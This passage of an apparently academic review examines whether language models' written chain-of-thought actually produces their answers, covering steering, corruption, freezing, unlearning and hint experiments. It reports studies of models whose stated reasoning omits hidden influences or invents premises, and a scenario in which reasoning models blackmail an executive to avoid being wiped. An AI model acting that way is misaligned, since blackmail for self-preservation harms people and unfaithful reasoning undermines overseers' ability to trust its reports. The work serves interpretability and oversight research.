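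In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a software tool before its first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. *Why2Speak* (2026), however, describes a model whose decision became readable only at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues also found many more invented reasons when they steered the decision. Steering toward a tool call changed the decision of Qwen3-4B in 62 of 100 cases on one benchmark. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 the model had made up facts, settings or user wishes. In another changed case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model declined, while the steered one set the volume to 100.

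Evidence from unsteered models gives less support to the idea that the answer shapes the steps. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Excluding the stated reason for the choice, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning did change with its answer. However, an overall similarity score can miss a change in a single decisive premise, such as which sport Messi plays.

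### The trouble with steering every token

Cox and colleagues computed their direction from activations before the reasoning, but added it at every token the model wrote, including the final answer. The steering could therefore have changed the answer in any of these ways:

- It changed an early answer, which the model then carried forward.
- It changed the content of each step as the model wrote it.
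- It tipped the choice between "yes" and "no" at the very end.

If steering tips the final choice, it would produce the non-entailment pattern, in which the steps are sound but the answer is wrong. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest turning the steering off before the final-answer phrase. They are right that the content of the steps does not explain the new answer in these cases, but a latent influence at the last token is different from an answer the model settled on early.

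That would not settle the confabulation cases. Steering the model toward "plausible" while it recalls which sport Messi plays might make it recall the wrong one, and the answer would then follow from the text in the ordinary way. In that case, the invented premise would be an effect of steering during the reasoning and would not show whether an early answer normally shapes the steps.

In reply, Cox and colleagues point out that the direction carries meaning beyond a bias toward one answer token. The logit lens translated it into general concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms, and the steered models produced false premises that fit the new answer. They conclude that the direction is relevant to the answer and available before the reasoning, but they take no position on whether steering edits an early commitment. A concept such as impossibility may matter at many points in the reasoning,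 so its presence at the start does not show that the answer was already final.

The tool-call experiment has the same weakness, because Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the response. The same steering changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning but only 29% without it. The written steps could have passed the change on and strengthened it, but reasoning also added hundreds of tokens at which the steering could act.

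Cox and colleagues tried steering on only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. It had almost no effect beyond the random baseline, even on Anachronisms, where the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9. A reasoning model's early answer may be readable but have little influence, or the steering method may have failed. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their own steering experiments because only some parts of its network run for each token, which requires a different technique.

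*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more local form of steering, which raises a model's latent confidence only at the last token of a sentence proposing an answer. This controlled whether the model went back on the proposal, and did so more reliably than changing the wording. A signal at one position can therefore affect how final an answer is, but that position was inside the reasoning, not before it.

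### Backup, by-product and intermediate link

Three causal graphs can represent the possible relations between an early answer and the written steps. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

- Backup: question → early answer → final answer. Separately, question → written steps, which would have led to the final answer if the early answer had been absent.
- By-product: question → early answer → final answer. Also, early answer → written steps, which lead nowhere.
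- Intermediate link: question → early answer → written steps → final answer.

Only the backup graph describes late preemption. In the pencil problem, a researcher could change the written 36 to 37, or change the early answer from 29 to 31 before the model starts writing.

| Graph | Final answer after 36 becomes 37 | Result after the early answer becomes 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 29 | Steps lead to 29, final answer is 31 |
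| By-product | 29 | Steps lead to 31, final answer is 31 |
| Intermediate link | 30 | Steps lead to 31, final answer is 31 |

Researchers need two experiments to distinguish a backup, a by-product and an intermediate link. Editing the text cannot separate a backup from a by-product, because the early answer prevails in both. Changing the early answer can separate those two, but it cannot separate a by-product from an intermediate link, since the written steps follow the early answer in both cases. This change must be confined to the time before the reasoning begins.

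None of the graphs fits Anachronisms by itself. The models mostly kept their answers when the text was removed, but they would have had to guess if the text were the only link. Misleading steps also had an effect, which rules out the text being only a backup or a by-product. At least two arrows must therefore be able to reach the final answer, one from the text and one that bypasses it.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already used graphs of this kind, but without a separate node for the early answer. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and neither affects the other. In a full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. Bao and colleagues altered either the reasoning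 or the instruction while holding the other constant, and kept an arrow only if accuracy changed significantly. Putting wrong numbers in the reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school problems from 74% to 2%, but its accuracy on long additions fell only from 78% to 76%. They therefore classified the grade-school problems as a causal chain and the additions as a common cause. The result for additions has the same weakness as any corruption test in which the answer doesn't change.

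Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much influence passes through the text and how much goes around it. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, pointing to an option the model had not chosen, and studied cases where the model switched to that option without mentioning the hint. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted option for a given question and text. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

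- Direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was often of similar size. It tended to be larger when metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, while the indirect effect tended to be larger when black squares marked the suggested option. The written steps can therefore fall between the extremes of by-product and intermediate link. However, a hint in the prompt is not an early answer, and the model may first use it while writing.

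### Small models trained on known rules

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer how a model had learned to use its text. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a task where they could check every answer against known rules. A typical example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96.

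The model could get the 96 from the written step with one operation, or from the question with two. Wang and colleagues made one source or the other less reliable by replacing numbers at random in the training data. The final answers stayed correct for the original question. With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of written steps, a three-layer model went through three modes after learning the format:

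- Stepwise: it answered from the written step and was right about 90% of the time.
- Mixed: it compared the question with the step and, if they disagreed, spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers.
- Skip-step: it answered from the question whatever the step was, and was right about 99% of the time.

When the researchers swapped the two error rates, the model kept using the written step. When both rates were 10%, it stayed in the mixed mode.

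Wang and colleagues then ran a corruption test, replacing the first number in the written step at random. Models trained on clean data almost always changed their answers, although the question contained everything they needed. As errors in the training steps became more common, models kept relying on the written step up to a threshold, after which their reliance fell sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute this continued reliance to a preference for simpler rules. The threshold was higher for harder questions, which had three operations instead of two.

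The skip-step model may correctly write 18 − 19, which is enough for a reader to finish the sum, but the step is not a backup for the model's own answer. The model answers from the question alone, so if the question contained an error, a correct step would not fix the answer. The step also doesn't have to be a by-product of an early answer, since the model can produce both from the question.

In the mixed mode, a corruption test would be misleading in the opposite direction, because the model would appear to rely on the text alone. Changing the written step stops the model from giving the answer, but so does changing the question. The model gives the answer only when the two sources agree, so neither can preempt the other by being sufficient on its own.

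Even in this task, a model's inputs and answers do not fully show which route it took. A model that used the written step when it matched the question, and otherwise worked from the question, would give the same answers as a skip-step model. This model would have to check the step against the question, and the mixed mode shows that a three-layer transformer can learn to do this.

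## Experiments that can tell the cases apart

A model can give the same answers whichever route it uses, so finding out how it got from the pencil question to 29 requires combining several interventions or looking inside the model. The table shows what six tests should find in five cases. "Stays" means the model still answers 29. Corrupting the text means changing the written 36 to 37. Disabling the latent route means the model can read its correct steps but can't work out 29 silently.

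| Test | Written route, silent backup | Latent route first | Symmetric overdetermination | Steps as by-product | Written route, no backup | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the text | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Run |
| Disable the latent route | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Stays | Approximated |
| Do both | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Approximated |
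| Corrupt at successive positions | Stays, but may change near the end | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes at any step the model needs | Run |
| Read internal states in the undisturbed run | 29 comes from the text | 29 comes from latent computation | 29 comes from both | 29 comes from latent computation | 29 comes from the text | Run in part |
| Freeze the latent state, then corrupt the text | Changes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Run on single steps, proposed for whole answers |

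Corrupting the text identifies the case where the written route has no backup, and disabling the latent route identifies the case where the text is a by-product. If there is a silent backup, the answer survives corruption of the text unless the experimenter also freezes the latent state. If the latent route came first, the text contributes nothing to the undisturbed run, whereas in symmetric overdetermination the text also supplies 29. No other row separates these last two cases.

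These predictions assume that a false step fails to supply 29 but doesn't overturn a 29 from the latent route. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, however, misleading text did overturn many early answers, so a changed answer is weaker evidence that there is no backup than the first row suggests.

### Disabling one route or both

It is hard to disable the latent route without harming the written one. Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's attention to the question, but information about the question can still reach the answer through the written steps. Hiding the question altogether, as Phan and colleagues did, prevents this, but the written steps may not repeat everything the model needs, such as which quantity the question asks for. If the model then no longer gives the answer, the steps may be a by-product or just incomplete.

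A cleaner version removes only a hint from the question. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they took a solution that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the solution 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

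The text could therefore carry the hint's influence by itself, which a mere by-product could not do. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, because the hint seems to bias many small choices as the model reasons. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint. In the original runs, the hint could also influence the answer directly, and the experiment doesn't show how much it did.

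Disabling both routes should change the answer in all five cases, so this test serves mainly as a check. If the model still answers 29, the experimenter has missed a source of the answer. For example, when Phan and colleagues hid the question, some answers were still right, which suggests that the corrupted text still contained correct information.

Mueller recommends joint interventions for finding redundant parts of a network. Testing every combination would take too long, so an experimenter can disable the parts already known to matter and look for others that then begin to matter. Mueller also suggests building small models with built-in preemption, so that researchers can test their methods on cases where they already know the right answer.

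### Freezing the latent state

To freeze the latent state, an experimenter first records the model's activations in the undisturbed run. The experimenter then changes the written 36 to 37 and, in every later pass, replaces any activations that could carry a silently computed 29 with the recorded ones. If the model now answers 30, it was using the written 36.

The same activations may also carry the result of the written 36. Overwriting all of them would restore the old text's influence along with the latent state, and the model would answer 29 even if it had relied on the text. Kang and colleagues avoided this by freezing attention patterns instead, so each position could still receive the new number. The model then followed the error much more often.

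Three checks would make such a result more convincing. Freezing without corruption should leave the answer at 29. On a problem the model can't solve silently, freezing shouldn't change how often an error carries through to the answer. And the new answer should be 30, since a model damaged by the intervention could give any wrong number.

The same method, reversed, can distinguish a latent route that came first from symmetric overdetermination. The experimenter disables the latent route while holding the text's contribution at its level in the undisturbed run. If the latent route came first, the text contributed nothing in that run, so the answer disappears. In symmetric overdetermination, the text was already supplying 29, so the answer stays.

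Observing a run without intervening is easier but can mislead. Attention to a sentence, for example, doesn't show what the model takes from it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the answer's attention to the written steps with its attention to the same sentences in random order. They treated a difference as a sign that the model was reading the content. They found no difference for Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics, yet deleting a sentence changed the model's answer 55% of the time.

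### Matching an easy problem with a hard one

An experimenter who can't freeze the backup can test a similar problem that has none. Suppose a longer problem takes a dozen dependent calculations to reach 36 pencils, of which someone gives away 7. The last line is again "36 − 7 = 29", but now the model can't reach 29 without its text. The experimenter changes the 36 to 37 and adjusts the earlier results to match, so that the model can't recompute 36 from them. If the model then answers 30, the written 36 produced the 29 in the longer problem, and perhaps in the easy one too.

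This experiment imitates Lewis's quasi-dependence, which judges whether a process is a cause by examining a duplicate that has no backup. The inference holds only if the model processes the 36 the same way in both problems. Wang and colleagues' small transformers switched from relying on the text to relying on the question at a different point when questions were harder. A large model may likewise rely on its text in long problems and on silent arithmetic in short ones.

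The experimenter can check for this by comparing how information travels from the 36 to the answer in the two undisturbed runs. Even if the paths match perfectly, a 29 computed silently in the easy problem might still take priority over the result from the text, as in trumping.

### Measuring confidence instead of the answer

Corruption may weaken a model's preference for 29 without changing its answer. Measuring the preference resembles Lewis's later test of influence, which also counts changes in how an effect happens. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a measure called normalized logit difference decay (NLDD). A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Let L be the lead of the right answer's logit over that of its strongest competitor:

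NLDD = 100 × (L<sub>original</sub> − L<sub>corrupted</sub>) / |L<sub>original</sub>|

If corruption cuts the lead of the right answer, 29, from 4 to 3, NLDD is 25 and the model still answers 29. At 100 the lead is gone, and above 100 a wrong answer is ahead. A negative value means that corruption increased the right answer's lead. Ye and colleagues first divide each lead by the typical spread of the model's logits to compare models, but the spread cancels out of the formula.

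They corrupted one step at a time, deleted the steps after it and immediately measured the lead, using 100 problems per task. The table gives the average NLDD for two tasks on which the models answered at least 99% of the uncorrupted problems correctly.

| Model | PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
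| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

On the logic puzzles, the method detected an effect on Llama that a test recording only answers would probably have mostly missed, because the right answer kept about four fifths of its lead on average. Ye and colleagues conclude from Gemma's negative score that its written steps rationalized an answer it already had. The choice of errors may also have contributed to that score. In their sample corruption, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added "No" might itself push a model toward answering "False".

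A low NLDD is ambiguous in much the same way as an unchanged answer. A partial fall could mean either that the backup is imperfect or that both routes contributed.

Ye and colleagues also used NLDD to compare positions. They call the step with the highest average score the reasoning horizon, place it 70 to 85% of the way through, and conclude that later steps contribute little. But it ranges from 63% of the way through to the last step, based on the step counts they list. A slow silent backup would produce a late peak, since an error near the end leaves it too little time. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at one step may only mean that the earlier steps were already sufficient. In that case, earlier parts of the text have preempted later ones.

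Jia and colleagues calculate how sensitive the answer's score is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token, then compare the written steps' share of this sensitivity with the question's. A tiny change might not activate a backup, so this measure could reveal a reliance on the text that full corruption hides. The measure ranked their two models in the expected order, whereas blocking attention to the steps had ranked them in reverse. But if the model begins to compensate as soon as the text weakens, as in the circuits that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the measure will still understate the text's role.

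### Replacing steps with ones the model might have written

Inserted errors are usually sentences that the model would not have written itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* warns that such an edit can change the answer merely because the altered text is unlike anything the model normally produces. Macar and colleagues found that unnatural edits can also have too little effect. They studied four reasoning models that sometimes blackmailed an executive in a fictional scenario, where an AI agent learns that he is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

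Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into models' written reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers also had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and chose ones with the intended meaning. These had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. A corruption test with handwritten errors may therefore understate how much the model uses its written reasoning.

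Resampling also revealed backups within the text. When the researchers replaced a sentence and let the model continue, it often expressed the same idea later. They resampled again each time this happened, then compared outcomes using only the continuations in which the idea never returned. Before this correction, all types of sentence appeared about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more than the others, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

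The correction resembles freezing a backup, but selecting continuations without a blackmail plan could make the plan look more influential than it was. A continuation may lack the plan because the model had already turned to another course of action.

Resampling is also poorly suited to the pencil problem. A capable model almost never writes that 3 × 12 is 37, so resampling would rarely produce a natural error to use. Suppressing a written repetition also doesn't stop the model from computing the same result silently.

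### Removing a step's content from the weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For each written step, they train a copy of the model to make that step's content words less likely, while trying to leave everything else intact. They then ask the copy for an answer without written reasoning. If unlearning any one step changes the answer, they count the original reasoning as faithful.

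Tutek and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text. For Llama 3 8B on elementary science questions, unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 18%. They argue that text edits underestimate faithfulness because a model can recover from its weights what an experimenter removes from its text.

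But the copies answer without any text, so the experiment tests the latent route. A changed answer suggests that silent computation relied on the knowledge the step expresses. This is evidence that the step describes a way the model can reach the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the written step when it had one. Removing the fact that 3 × 12 is 36 from the pencil model could make both its written and latent routes fail.

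An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues note that the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had several valid ways to reach the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on faithfulness.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, give reason to doubt that. Unlearning the real steps changed 36.3% of Llama 3 8B's answers on average, compared with 22.1% for irrelevant sentences and 24.7% for the real steps with their words in random order. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from disturbing the model. Longer reasoning also gives this method more chances to find a change, because a change in any one copy is enough. The rates for irrelevant sentences rose with the number of steps too.

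The gap between real and irrelevant steps was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative ways of reaching an answer, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a model that unlearns one step will often still have another way to reach the answer, and the method will become less informative as models grow.

### Can redundancy explain why deleted steps don't matter?

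Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed, a rate they call necessity. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, its necessity was 0.1%. They call such reasoning decorative. They recognize that a model with several independent ways to reach an answer would score low even if it used its written steps, and they try to rule this out with a mathematical bound.

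If k independent pathways are each sufficient for the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, or 1/k of the total. Basu and Chakraborty infer that necessity N is at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4, they conclude that k would have to be at least 1,000, which is absurd for judging a film review.

The inequality N ≤ 1/k gives k ≤ 1/N. With N = 0.001, GPT-5.4 could have at most 1,000 pathways, so the result is compatible with two.

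If a model has two sufficient pathways and a deletion disrupts one, the other still produces the answer, so necessity is 0, not 1/2. It is also 0 for any larger number of pathways. It is therefore a deeper mistake to treat the share of pathways disrupted as the share of answers changed. A model with k pathways would have a necessity of 1/k if it had no backup and chose one pathway at random in each run.

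One written route and one silent backup are enough to explain a necessity near zero, because deleting text leaves the backup intact. The bound assumes that the pathways are independent. If they shared a step, deleting it could disrupt all of them.

Basu and Chakraborty also gave the models one written step at a time, and GPT-5.4 recovered its answer from a single step 98% of the time. But the prompt included the film review, so the model could have judged the review directly.

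The high scores are questionable too. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% on the reviews, but when given the review and one step, it recovered its answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" should succeed about half the time, so many of its replies were probably missing or unreadable. Such failures could also have inflated its necessity.

### What a reader can conclude from the written steps

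Someone reading the steps may want to know how the model reached its answer, or whether changing a step would have changed the answer. These questions need separate tests when there is a silent backup, because the written steps can produce the answer even if changing one of them would not have changed it.

| Case | Do the steps describe what produced the answer? | Does the answer depend on the steps? |
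|---|---|---|
| Written route, no backup | Yes | Yes |
| Written route, silent backup | Yes | No |
| Symmetric overdetermination | In part | No |
| Latent route first | No | No |
| Steps as by-product | No | No |

If the model used its written steps and had no silent backup, a reader can trace the answer through them and expect that changing a step will affect the answer. With a silent backup, the steps still show how the model reached 29 in this run, but correcting or blocking one may not change the answer. The backup therefore matters more to someone editing the steps to change what the model will do than to someone reading them to learn what it did.

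In symmetric overdetermination, the text describes only one of two contributions. If the latent route reached the answer first, or the written steps are a by-product, the steps don't reliably show how the model got the answer, although they might happen to match the silent computation. A reader can still check them as an argument. If 3 × 12 is 36 and 36 − 7 is 29, the answer is right however the model found it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that such text can be useful, for example to a doctor checking a diagnosis, but warns that it may hide systematic errors in the computation that produced the answer.

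Researchers disagree about whether steps with a silent backup are faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* requires four things of a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: changing a step affects the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasons.
- Completeness: the text includes every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows appropriate standards, such as logic.

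The paper counts a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. It applies this test to redundant pathways and concludes that a step fails if the model can get the answer without it. By that standard, the written 36 is unfaithful whenever the model has a silent backup, even if the model used the written 36 to get its answer.

The best argument for this view is that an explanation should describe a mechanism as well as a single run. The line "36 − 7 = 29" suggests that the answer would have been 30 if the 36 had been 37. If the model would still answer 29, the text misdescribes how it works. The paper defines faithfulness as a correct causal abstraction, which is a simplified causal model of the computation. Such a model should predict what happens after a change.

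But the paper's standard is more lenient for latent shortcuts, which bypass the full written reasoning. If the written steps still have a measurable effect, an unmentioned shortcut counts only as a failure of completeness, and the paper calls the text "lossy, not false". Omitting a silent backup that never ran seems less serious than omitting a shortcut that did.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that written reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any text must compress what happens inside a model. They generated further solutions to questions containing a hint and checked whether any mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one would mention a professor's suggestion reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Hints in metadata or visual markers mostly went unmentioned. The Gemma result fits their view that models often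 leave out influences they could have mentioned, but a later solution doesn't show what produced an earlier one.

They also found that measures of faithfulness disagree, and silent backups explain part of the disagreement. One measure replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the text as faithful only if the answer changes. It therefore counts the text as unfaithful whenever the model has an effective silent backup, even if the model used the text. The unlearning measure applies only when the model gives the same answer without written steps. The two measures can therefore count almost entirely different sets of responses as faithful.

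If faithfulness means describing the process that produced the answer, steps that the model used are faithful even if it had a silent backup. It would be odd to call them unfaithful, because two models could then write the same steps and use them in the same way, yet only the one that couldn't solve the problem silently would count as faithful. Steps with a silent backup still fail the relevance criterion, which is the right one for predicting what a model will do when its text changes.
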